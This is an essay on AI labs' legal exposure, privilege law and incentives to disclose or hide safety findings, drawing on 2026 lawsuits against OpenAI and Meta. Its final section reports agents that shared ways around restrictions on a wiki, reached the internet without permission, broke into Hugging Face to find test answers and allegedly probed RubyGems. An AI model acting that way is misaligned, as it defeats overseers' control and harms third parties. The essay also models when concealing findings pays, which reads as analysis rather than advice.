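In 2026, state governments began to cite AI labs' own statements in lawsuits against them. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Most of the examples concern ChatGPT users, especially children, but the states also raise the danger of agents committing computer crimes, and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

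According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also argue that OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research helped give a false impression of safety. The Associated Press reported that the states contend the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

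Other plaintiffs have taken a similar approach. Florida, the first state to sue, brought claims in June including gross negligence, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). Its attorney general accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings". Texas sued on October 23, and its complaint opens with an old remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" (Smalley 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit, quotes a warning by OpenAI's top safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" as proof that the company knew its product was dangerous.

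California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November, makes the fullest use of a lab's own safety work. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". It points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that the company knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions. It also contrasts OpenAI's public assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring with what happened, and alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

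One of California's legal theories is public nuisance, which covers conditions that harm a whole community. What the defendant knew can decide such a case. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard they helped create, which is harder to show than that they should have known. The court accepted evidence that was many decades old. A company's past warnings are therefore especially useful to a state that sues on this theory.

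California also quotes OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. For a cautious lawyer, this is close to the worst case, since the state used information OpenAI had given it to sue the company. But OpenAI was answering an investigation backed by subpoenas, not volunteering a report. The state also accuses OpenAI of holding back information, and uses the word "stonewall".

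None of this proves the states will win. The suits are new, they present only the states' version, and no court has decided them. Even in Florida's case, the oldest, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists a request for a temporary injunction, filed on September 28, as the latest step. The suits are also a limited test of what happens to an internal memo, because much of their material comes from blog posts, interviews, pledges and admissions that were already public. Internal records will matter more as discovery proceeds. New York's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI's internal policies on its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

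### Meta's research on young users

The litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is further along. Meta employed researchers to study how its services affected teenagers. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave journalists and officials thousands of internal documents, including a slide stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues. The researchers' shorthand, which overstated their result, became famous. State attorneys general opened an investigation that year, and 42 of them sued in 2023, relying in part on the company's own research.

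A later disclosure better illustrates the chilling effect. Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a 2020 project, code-named Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the plaintiffs, Meta then ended the work and buried the result. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. Its opponents in court obtained the study even though Meta had chosen not to publish it, just as they obtained the messages Judge Williams examined, in which researchers discussed their lawyers' advice.

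In 2026 the cases went badly for Meta overall, though not uniformly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 24–25 | Verdict in New Mexico, then a Los Angeles jury finds that Meta and YouTube harmed a young user |
| June 9 | Judge refuses to overturn the Los Angeles verdict |
| July | Meta appeals; a Florida teenager drops a separate case against it days before trial |
| August 26 | Meta settles with 47 states during a federal trial |
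| October | Meta settles with a teenage plaintiff during another trial |

*'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported the two March verdicts. The Los Angeles case was about addictive design (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta's appeal could still overturn the verdict (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In the Florida case, the other defendants had already settled when the plaintiff withdrew (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during trial in October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

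The August settlement was by far the largest. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) put it at $17 billion, and a later Associated Press story put it at $18 billion. Meta also agreed to stronger protections for children, and it settled before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

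The settlement doesn't quite show that studying a product's harms is expensive, though a company lawyer could easily conclude that it does. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much of the $17 billion reflects the internal research rather than the design of the apps, the number of young users or the prospect of Zuckerberg testifying. If Meta had done no research, it would still have faced parents, doctors and former employees, but its lawyers could more easily have argued that it hadn't known about the harms.

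### Why silence can cost more

Not knowing about a danger is a poor defense for a company that should have looked for it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. A lab that never checked whether its models could escape would have no damaging memo, but it would have to explain why it didn't run a test that its competitors run. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice, so voluntary standards for managing AI risk may carry legal weight. California's suit already treats ignorance as a fault, emphasizing that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

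A timely warning can also be a defense. If the lab had told the hospital that its agents sometimes leave the systems they are meant to use, and had explained how to block them, the family's failure-to-warn claim would be much weaker. But the warning has to reach someone who can act on it, and a confidential report to a state office would not have warned the hospital. The report would still help the lab against a claim of fraud or a demand for punitive damages, since it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger it reported to officials.

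A vague warning is worse for a lab in court than a specific one. Altman's remark about the end of the world didn't include any advice on how users could protect themselves, so it does little to defend OpenAI, but Texas can use it to argue that the company knew of the danger. A warning also doesn't excuse a reckless release. If a lab reports a serious fault to officials and then releases the model without fixing it, the report is dated proof of what the lab knew.

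The other argument for openness is that concealment, once discovered, does a company more harm than the fact it hid. It can turn a negligence case into a fraud case and pause the time limit for suing. In 2015 General Motors agreed to forfeit $900 million to resolve federal criminal charges that it had hidden a deadly ignition-switch defect from its safety regulator and misled consumers. The defect had come to light through a lawsuit over one driver's death, when an engineer working for the family's lawyers noticed that the company had changed the part without changing the part number.

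Such cases are a biased sample, however, because they include only companies, such as General Motors, whose secrets came out. A lawyer who has handled secrets that stayed hidden may reasonably believe that silence usually works. The argument therefore depends on how likely a hidden finding is to surface.

### The choice in invented numbers

The calculation below uses invented figures to make the disagreement clearer. Suppose a lab has a safety finding it could lawfully keep to itself, and its managers care only about the company's money.

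| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Chance that the fault causes harm and a lawsuit | 5% |
| s | Chance that the hidden finding surfaces in that lawsuit | varies |
| L0 | Loss if nobody can prove that the lab knew | $100 million |
| Lk | Loss if the plaintiffs prove concealment | $500 million |
| Ld | Loss if the lab had disclosed the finding | $300 million |
| C | Cost of the regulatory attention that disclosure brings | $5 million |

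The expected cost of silence is h × [(1 − s) × L0 + s × Lk]. The expected cost of disclosure is h × Ld + C, or 5% of $300 million plus $5 million, which is $20 million regardless of s.

| Chance that the finding surfaces (s) | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million | $20 million |
| 20% | $9 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $15 million | $20 million |
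| 75% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 100% | $25 million | $20 million |

On these numbers, a lab should stay silent unless it thinks the finding has at least a 75 percent chance of coming out. This is true even though proven concealment costs five times as much as a case with no proof of knowledge, because the lab pays for concealment only if someone discovers it but pays C whenever it discloses.

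The 6D effect works by raising s. If the engineer writes a memo, it will probably come out in discovery, and s might rise from 20 percent to 75 percent, at which point silence costs as much as disclosure. Casper's policy of writing everything down would push labs toward openness in this way. But a manager who saw the same table could decide to keep s at 20 percent by asking the engineer to report the next finding by phone, so that there is no memo.

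The cost of regulatory attention matters most when harm is unlikely. If h falls below 2.5 percent, silence is cheaper even when the finding is certain to surface. If timely disclosure works as a defense and lowers Ld from $300 million to $100 million, the break-even value of s drops from 75 percent to 25 percent. Cautious lawyers and advocates of openness disagree largely about the size of Ld, and there is little evidence on it.

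Disclosure may also lower h, the chance of harm, because officials might spot a flaw in the repair or warn other labs and likely victims. If s is 20 percent, disclosure would have to cut the chance of harm from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent to match the cost of silence. If s is 50 percent, a cut to 3.3 percent would be enough. The lab can fix the fault without telling anyone, so only the reduction from outside help counts as a benefit of disclosure.

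The calculation leaves out the people who would be hurt, who are the main reason to want disclosure. It also leaves out cases like the state suits, in which a company can face penalties for false safety claims even if no one was injured. It assumes that the company can pay. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the lab under every scenario, L0, Lk and Ld all shrink to whatever the lab is worth, and staying silent leaves the lab better off by exactly C. Managers also have different incentives from the company, because they bear the embarrassment of disclosure now, while a lawsuit may come after they have left, although Texas is trying to hold Altman personally liable.

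It also uses a single value, Ld, for disclosure, although that value would depend on who received the report and whether the report included the lawyers' own investigation.

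## What legal privilege protects, and how sharing a finding can forfeit it

Privilege is largely why the legal risk of disclosure depends on who receives the report and what it contains. Premise 2 of the chilling-effect claim is that sharing a finding with a government adds to the company's legal exposure. This is usually true of a report that lawyers commissioned, because a company that gives a privileged document to an agency generally has to give it to private plaintiffs too. But privilege rarely covers an engineer's test records, so the company usually has no protection to lose by sharing them.

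### Two kinds of protection

Lawyers often use "privilege" for two separate rules. One of them, attorney-client privilege, covers communications between a client and a lawyer if their purpose is to obtain or give legal advice and both parties intend to keep them confidential and do so. It doesn't cover a message that fails any of these conditions, even if a lawyer wrote it.

Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The author can be a consultant or an engineer. The Supreme Court established the rule in 1947 in *Hickman v. Taylor*, reasoning that if opponents could demand lawyers' files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The Court accepted this chilling-effect argument without statistics.

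| | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Confidential communications for legal advice | Documents prepared because of expected litigation |
| Can an opponent's need overcome it? | No | Often for facts, very rarely for a lawyer's opinions |
| Usual way to lose it | Showing the document to almost any outsider | Showing the document to an adversary, or to someone likely to pass it on to one |

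### What the company told its lawyers, and what happened

The leading case on corporate privilege is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was paying foreign officials to win government business. The company's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and, with outside lawyers, interviewed them and 33 other employees. In March 1976 Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and sent a copy of the report to the tax authorities. The tax authorities immediately opened an investigation and later demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, which Upjohn refused to hand over.

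A lower court had held that privilege covered only employees senior enough to act on the lawyers' advice, partly because it feared creating a broad "zone of silence" around companies. The Supreme Court disagreed, since lawyers often need information that only junior staff have. It thought the government would lose little, because privilege protects communications but doesn't cover the underlying facts. A client doesn't have to reveal what it told its lawyer, but "may not refuse to disclose any relevant fact within his knowledge". Upjohn, the company in the case, had given the tax authorities a list of the people its lawyers had questioned, and agents had already interviewed about 25 of them.

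In the example of the model that escaped its test environment, opponents could therefore ask an engineer under oath what the model did, even if the engineer had already told the company's lawyer. They could not ask what the engineer said to the lawyer, and they usually could not get the lawyer's notes just because the notes contain facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who relied on the Supreme Court's sentence about facts to demand a county lawyer's investigation notes, and treats this as a misreading.

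Upjohn's conduct also suggests how a lab could report a finding without forfeiting privilege. The company told two agencies what had happened but withheld its lawyers' papers, and the courts upheld its right to withhold them. But the report also set off a tax investigation, a kind of risk that privilege law can't remove.

### Documents with a legal and a technical purpose

Labs investigate test failures both to repair their models and to learn whether they could be sued. Most courts protect documents with such mixed purposes only if their primary purpose was legal advice. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., adopted a looser test, which requires only that legal advice be one of the significant purposes of an internal investigation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, preferred the primary-purpose test in 2021 but left open whether the looser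 one might apply in a close case. The Supreme Court agreed to hear that dispute, then dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding which test applies.

Judges often review such documents line by line. In a 2025 order in a case over Meta's alleged downloading of pirated works, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the company redact entries in which its lawyers gave advice. The court did not protect the entries of an employee who had changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW" and then carried out a company policy, because they contained no legal advice or request for it.

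Work-product protection has a similar limit. Courts generally deny it to a document that the company would have written in much the same form even if it had not expected a lawsuit. A lab that wants its model to work would investigate an escape anyway, so an engineering team's analysis is unlikely to qualify, particularly before anyone has been harmed.

### Why one agency's copy is usually open to everyone

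Selective waiver would let a company show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit adopted this rule in a single paragraph of its 1978 decision in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith*. The court feared that companies would otherwise be slower to hire outside lawyers to investigate suspected wrongdoing. Ten other federal appeals courts have since considered the rule, and all have rejected it.

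During federal investigations that began in 2002, the telecommunications company Qwest gave the SEC and the Justice Department more than 220,000 pages of protected documents and held back another 390,000. Both agencies signed confidentiality agreements, but these let them pass the documents on when that would further their own duties. Shareholders suing Qwest demanded the 220,000 pages. The Tenth Circuit left in place an order to produce them, with the lawyers' own opinions blacked out (Murphy, 2006, *In re Qwest Communications International Inc*).

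The Ninth Circuit's ruling matters more for AI labs, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. It arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer for the creators' heirs accused a former employee of stealing files, and gave the files to federal prosecutors, who had promised in writing not to share them with private parties unless a law or court order required it. *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (O'Scannlain, 2012) held that the disclosure had waived the privilege despite the prosecutors' letter, even though the lawyer was the apparent victim of a crime. A subpoena for the documents didn't preserve the privilege either, because the lawyer had complied without challenging it.

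Judges who reject selective waiver argue mainly that the privilege exists to help clients speak frankly to their lawyers, and that letting companies share documents with an agency while keeping them privileged against everyone else doesn't serve that purpose. They also say it would let companies choose which opponents see their secrets. O'Scannlain added that the Eighth Circuit's fear had "proven unjustified", since companies had continued to hire outside investigators and cooperate with officials without the rule. Danny Boggs, who dissented when the Sixth Circuit rejected selective waiver in 2002, argued that encouraging cooperation is another way to promote obedience to the law, and that an exception needn't rest on the privilege's original purpose.

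The evidence that companies cooperate despite the risk of waiver comes mostly from companies that officials were already investigating. Qwest, for example, needed to placate prosecutors. A lab whose model escaped in a private test has no such pressure, so the fear of waiver could weigh more heavily in its decision whether to report. The courts' observation is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would voluntarily report problems that officials don't know about.

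Giving a document to technical staff who can't punish the company may still forfeit privilege. In 1997 the First Circuit held that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had forfeited both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection for papers it gave to a defense audit agency, and the tax authorities could then demand them. The court treated the auditors as potential adversaries because they could have disputed the university's bills. A lab could argue that a testing institute is different, particularly if the institute has promised confidentiality and cannot bring cases. The Second and Seventh Circuits have left open the possibility that a confidentiality agreement could preserve protection, but a lab can't count on winning that argument.

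Many claims that a lab might face, such as negligence and consumer deception, arise under state law, and state privilege rules usually apply to those claims even in federal court. In 2004, a California appeals court held that McKesson HBOC, a health-care company, had waived protection for an investigation report and interview notes by giving them to federal officials, even under a confidentiality agreement.

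### Rule 502 and the privilege for self-criticism

Congress dealt with part of this problem in 2008 by enacting Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which limits the scope of the waiver when a company discloses privileged material to a federal agency. The waiver extends to undisclosed material only if the company waived intentionally, both sets of material concern the same subject, and they "ought in fairness" to be considered together. The lab could hand over one privileged report without automatically exposing every message its lawyers wrote about the model.

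The rule doesn't protect the report itself. Its drafters considered a selective-waiver provision, but Congress left it out. A judge can order that disclosure in a pending lawsuit doesn't waive privilege, and the company can rely on that order in other courts, but a lab that volunteers a finding usually has no pending lawsuit in which to ask for one. O'Scannlain quoted a statement of congressional intent that the provision for these orders gives courts no basis for letting parties agree to selective waiver. The limit on how far a waiver spreads applies only to disclosures to federal agencies or in federal proceedings, so reports to California's Office of Emergency Services or a British testing institute would fall outside it. Congress can prevent waiver by statute, and has done so for banks that share documents with their regulators.

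Some lower courts have recognized a separate privilege for "self-critical analysis" that lets a company keep its candid internal reviews private whether or not a lawyer took part. It would help safety teams, but few companies can rely on it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of a ship's safety meetings. The Ninth Circuit held that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews carried out before an accident, because companies have many other reasons to hold them, including the wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits. AI labs also have commercial reasons to test their models, so a court would probably reach the same conclusion about most evaluations.

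### Red-teaming under a lawyer's direction

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find and fix weaknesses. It produces prompts, outputs, notes and reports, any of which could later be evidence that the company knew of a danger. The company may respond by having a lawyer direct the work and claiming privilege over it.

In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, the AI lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke recommend that companies keep red-teaming findings privileged by running two separate programs. One team tests general performance for business purposes, while another works for lawyers, preferably outside counsel, and looks for outputs that could create legal liability, such as copied text or discrimination. They advise hiring different contractors for each program, stating the legal purpose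 in the lawyers' contracts, and tying the findings to specific legal risks. The arrangement follows a data-breach case in which the retailer Target kept its lawyers' investigation privileged by running an ordinary one alongside it.

Under this arrangement, only employees who need the results for the legal task should have access to them, so the group "should be kept as small as possible". An engineer training the next model may not be in it. The lawyers write that the safest course with regulators and the public is "to not disclose any material based on the red teaming endeavor", or to keep any disclosure minimal and general. When they wrote this, an order by President Joe Biden still required companies to give the government red-team results for the most capable models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

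This advice directly supports premise 3, that lawyers tell companies to share less. But it is general advice to companies that build or use AI, and it doesn't establish how any large lab organizes its tests. Eichen and colleagues also concede that privilege is harder to claim over tests of general performance with no defined regulatory context. When they wrote, a test of whether a model will escape seemed to fit that description. California now requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, which gives lawyers a better argument that such tests have a legal purpose. The argument is still difficult because a lab that has published a safety framework would run the tests anyway.

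Eichen and colleagues also warn that disclosing even a summary of a privileged red-teaming report can waive protection for related documents. The risk is real if the summary reveals the lawyers' analysis, but much smaller if the lab uses its ordinary records to describe what the model did. The courts in the OpenAI and Meta cases below have since made a similar distinction.

### OpenAI's messages in the copyright cases

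Authors and publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for training its models on their work. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis, and OpenAI used them in two datasets for training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The company deleted both in mid-2022. The plaintiffs want to know why, because evidence that OpenAI knowingly broke the law could raise damages from as little as $750 to as much as $150,000 per work, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025).

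On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over a first batch of documents, including messages about model safety. According to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, Wang held that privilege did not cover some messages about "model safety and training" in which employees considered ignoring legal advice, or asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, without stating the advice or the question. She also ordered OpenAI to produce employees' discussions of technical problems and risks in its models where they contained no legal advice, but let it withhold passages that recorded its lawyers' advice.

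At its general counsel's direction, OpenAI had also set up a channel on the workplace messaging service Slack for seeking and giving legal advice. Wang judged the channel's messages one at a time and ordered the company to hand over several. The case concerns copyright, so the "safety" messages may have little to do with dangerous behavior, but Wang's reasoning does not depend on their subject.

The closest thing to a ruling on whether privilege covers red-teaming concerned a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's answers to them. OpenAI said employees and lawyers had written the prompts after in-house counsel told staff to work together on copyright compliance. Wang found no privilege label, no comments from in-house lawyers, and only two entries suggesting that someone contact one, so she treated the spreadsheet as a business document. A lab that followed the advice of Eichen and colleagues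 would have a stronger case, because it would record the legal purpose in its documents from the start.

The harder fight was about messages with lawyers. In March 2024, OpenAI's outside counsel had told the plaintiffs that the company deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". When the plaintiffs asked for more, OpenAI said that its reasons for the deletion were privileged, and in June 2025 tried to withdraw the earlier wording. On November 24, 2025, Wang ruled that it had waived privilege. She gave these grounds:

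- It had disclosed one of its supposedly privileged reasons.
- It kept changing what it claimed as privileged.
- By denying that it had knowingly infringed copyright, it had put its own good faith in question.

The order covered lawyers' messages about the deletion and, as Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* notes, required OpenAI's in-house lawyers to testify.

District Judge Sidney Stein reversed her on February 6, 2026, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026). He held that the phrase "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had disclosed nothing privileged. He quoted a 2025 Sixth Circuit ruling that "the disclosure of non-privileged material never waives the attorney-client privilege". He thought OpenAI's later statements were "inartful" but not inconsistent enough to justify a waiver. OpenAI also did not waive privilege by merely denying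 wrongdoing. It would have done so if it had argued in its defense that it honestly believed its conduct was lawful, because the plaintiffs would then have been entitled to see what its lawyers had told it.

The ruling is reassuring for safety disclosure because it lets a lab give an official a plain factual reason for its decision without having to hand over its lawyers' files. But because of the limit on good-faith defenses, a lab that later said it kept quiet because it sincerely believed the law didn't require a report might have to reveal the legal advice behind that belief.

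A cautious lawyer could read the same history as a warning against giving reasons, since a company that gives none has less to explain. Four words in a routine letter led to a fight over OpenAI's privileged messages that lasted ten months after the plaintiffs filed their first motion on the subject. OpenAI lost at first, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that even at the January hearing, Stein told the company its shifting position was "not a good look". Stein's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

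### When a lawyer's advice loses protection

Privilege doesn't cover communications that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. This crime-fraud exception is the main way outsiders might see a lawyer's advice to suppress safety research. A party invoking it must usually show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof.

Courts have disagreed about whether the crime-fraud exception to privilege applies to Meta. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied it to lawyers' advice to remove or block parts of Meta's research. She relied heavily on the timing of the documents, which dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when families were already suing over harm to young users. She reasoned that the advice could obscure Meta's liability in those lawsuits, misconduct that the court called "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system".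 She did not decide that Meta had committed fraud. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

Williams also rejected the District of Columbia's argument that Meta waived privilege when an executive denied in an interview that the company buried unwelcome research, and when researchers testified in general terms about lawyers' involvement. Williams reasoned that none of them had disclosed a specific piece of legal advice, which helps companies that speak publicly.

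In January 2026 two California courts examined the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that privilege protects advice on the direction of future research, how to characterize it and whether to publish it, as long as the company doesn't destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation.

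Williams had meanwhile refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in its account of the documents, according to *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026). Meta then asked the District's highest court to intervene, but the court declined in July, finding no "adequate basis" for the extraordinary order Meta wanted (Mealey's, *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception*, 2026). Meta had to show a clear and indisputable error, so the denial doesn't mean the court endorsed Williams's reasoning.

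The Chamber objects that under Williams's approach, nearly all advice on reducing legal risk, including routine training in careful writing, could count as obscuring liability. The objection has some force, because her order doesn't clearly distinguish ordinary caution from obscuring liability. But according to the researchers, Meta's lawyers wanted findings removed, which goes beyond careful writing.

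Under the California rulings, an AI lab's lawyer could advise it to narrow a study of escapes, or to withhold the results from officials who haven't asked for them, and the advice would normally stay secret. The study itself would remain open to discovery. In Washington, the same advice would be less protected if the lab already faced lawsuits over its models' behavior, as OpenAI now does.

### Three documents from one test

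Suppose the lab with the escaped model wants help from a federal testing institute, and the institute's staff ask to see the lab's records. Sharing some of them will be legally riskier for the lab than sharing others.

A raw evaluation log lists the commands the model ran and the messages it produced. Privilege doesn't normally cover it, because the lab's software generates it in every test and engineers use it to find faults. The lab therefore loses no privilege by sharing the log, though doing so could still prompt an investigation or a lawsuit. If the test was part of a red-teaming program that lawyers ran, the lab may be able to claim protection for the log, but sharing it would probably forfeit that claim. Under Rule 502, the lab would lose protection for other records from the program only if fairness required it.

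A root-cause report that outside lawyers commission to advise on liability and reporting duties is the document most likely to be privileged. Protection can cover the report, its drafts and the interview notes, as long as few people see them. It doesn't cover the log or the engineers' knowledge of what happened. If the lab gives the report to the institute, most federal courts would let plaintiffs obtain it, even if the institute had promised confidentiality. The lab would lose the most by sharing this document, since it may state in one place what went wrong, who knew, and which legal duties the lab may have breached.

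The lab can avoid this loss by having engineers write a separate technical account from the log. This should be easier than in a bribery case, where investigators rely on what witnesses told the lawyers, because much of the evidence about a model's escape is in machine records that no lawyer created. But if only the lawyers' team analyzed the failure, the lab has no unprivileged analysis to send. Someone would have to repeat the work, and a busy lab might never do so. Privilege could then keep a finding from officials even though nobody decided to hide it.

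Engineers can also undermine the protection before the report is written. Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) describes a defendant who discussed his case with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and gave the resulting documents to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied to them. If an engineer drafts an account of legal risks with a chatbot, without instructions from counsel, that account could also be unprotected.

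Privilege gives little protection to a draft system card, the safety report that a lab publishes with a model, because the lab writes it for the public. A lawyer's legal advice in comments on the draft is privileged, and some courts also protect a draft that staff send to a lawyer for legal advice. A lawyer's suggestions about style or marketing generally aren't privileged. In May 2026, for example, a judge in the Meta litigation protected an employee's exchanges with in-house lawyers who wanted changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

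The lab can usually send the draft to the institute without forfeiting any privilege if it first removes the lawyers' comments. If it leaves them in by mistake, it may waive protection for them. The draft's contents pose a larger risk. If the draft describes the escape and the published card omits it, officials can compare the two and ask whether the card breaches the state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Plaintiffs could make the same comparison through discovery, but only after someone had found a reason to sue.

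## What OpenAI told governments about its 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 give outsiders a rare chance to test premise 4 of the chilling-effect claim, that labs keep quiet where disclosure is optional. Independent researchers found some of the incidents on the open internet, so anyone can compare what happened with what the company had told officials. The incidents also led to an allegation, which OpenAI denies, that its legal advisers resisted a wider investigation. This allegation is relevant to premise 3, that lawyers advise companies to record and share less.

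### The incidents

From May 24 to June 22, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board to share answers to their tasks and ways around the company's restrictions. The site had attracted about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (Riley, 2026), the agents left about 17,000 posts there and roughly another thousand on other sites, under more than 3,700 names. They had permission to read the wiki but not to write on it, according to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

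In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with some of its usual safeguards off. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas who drew on the published investigations, about 1,200 agents coordinated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

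On September 11, independent researchers reported a third incident, also from May, in which OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

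Most of the internal dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its own investigation. The dates for the wiki come from Riley.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents start leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system, then reach the internet without permission |
| May 24 | An agent first writes to the wiki |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorized messages and internet access |
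| June 21–22 | Someone on OpenAI's network browses the wiki, and the posts stop the next day |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident over the internal system, and later resumes testing |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI traces the break-in to its own models, then tells Hugging Face and the public |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organizations |
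| August 10 | House Democrats write to both companies |
| August 24–31 | Anthropic replies, OpenAI publishes its investigation, and OpenAI replies |
| September 4–5 | Researchers and Reuters reveal the wiki posts, and OpenAI confirms them |
| September 7 | The European Commission says it has received an incident report |
| September 16 | OpenAI announces a framework for reporting misalignment |
| October 14 | Euronews reveals that the EU has sent questions to both companies |

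### When OpenAI knew about the wiki

The visits from OpenAI's network on June 21 suggest that someone at the company had found the posts by then, particularly as the posts stopped a day later. But two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials learned of the incident "weeks" before September 4. An engineer may have cut off the traffic in June without telling executives until later that summer.

OpenAI has admitted to a similar internal failure. The team that saw unauthorized messages in late May did not make the importance of those messages clear to the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident, and testing resumed. Casar pointed out that the company's security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on June 27. A company can therefore leave officials uninformed without any involvement from lawyers, because its managers don't know what its engineers know.

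If OpenAI first knew about the wiki posts on June 21, it kept them to itself for 75 days, until outsiders published them. It disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it.

### Why it disclosed one incident and not the other

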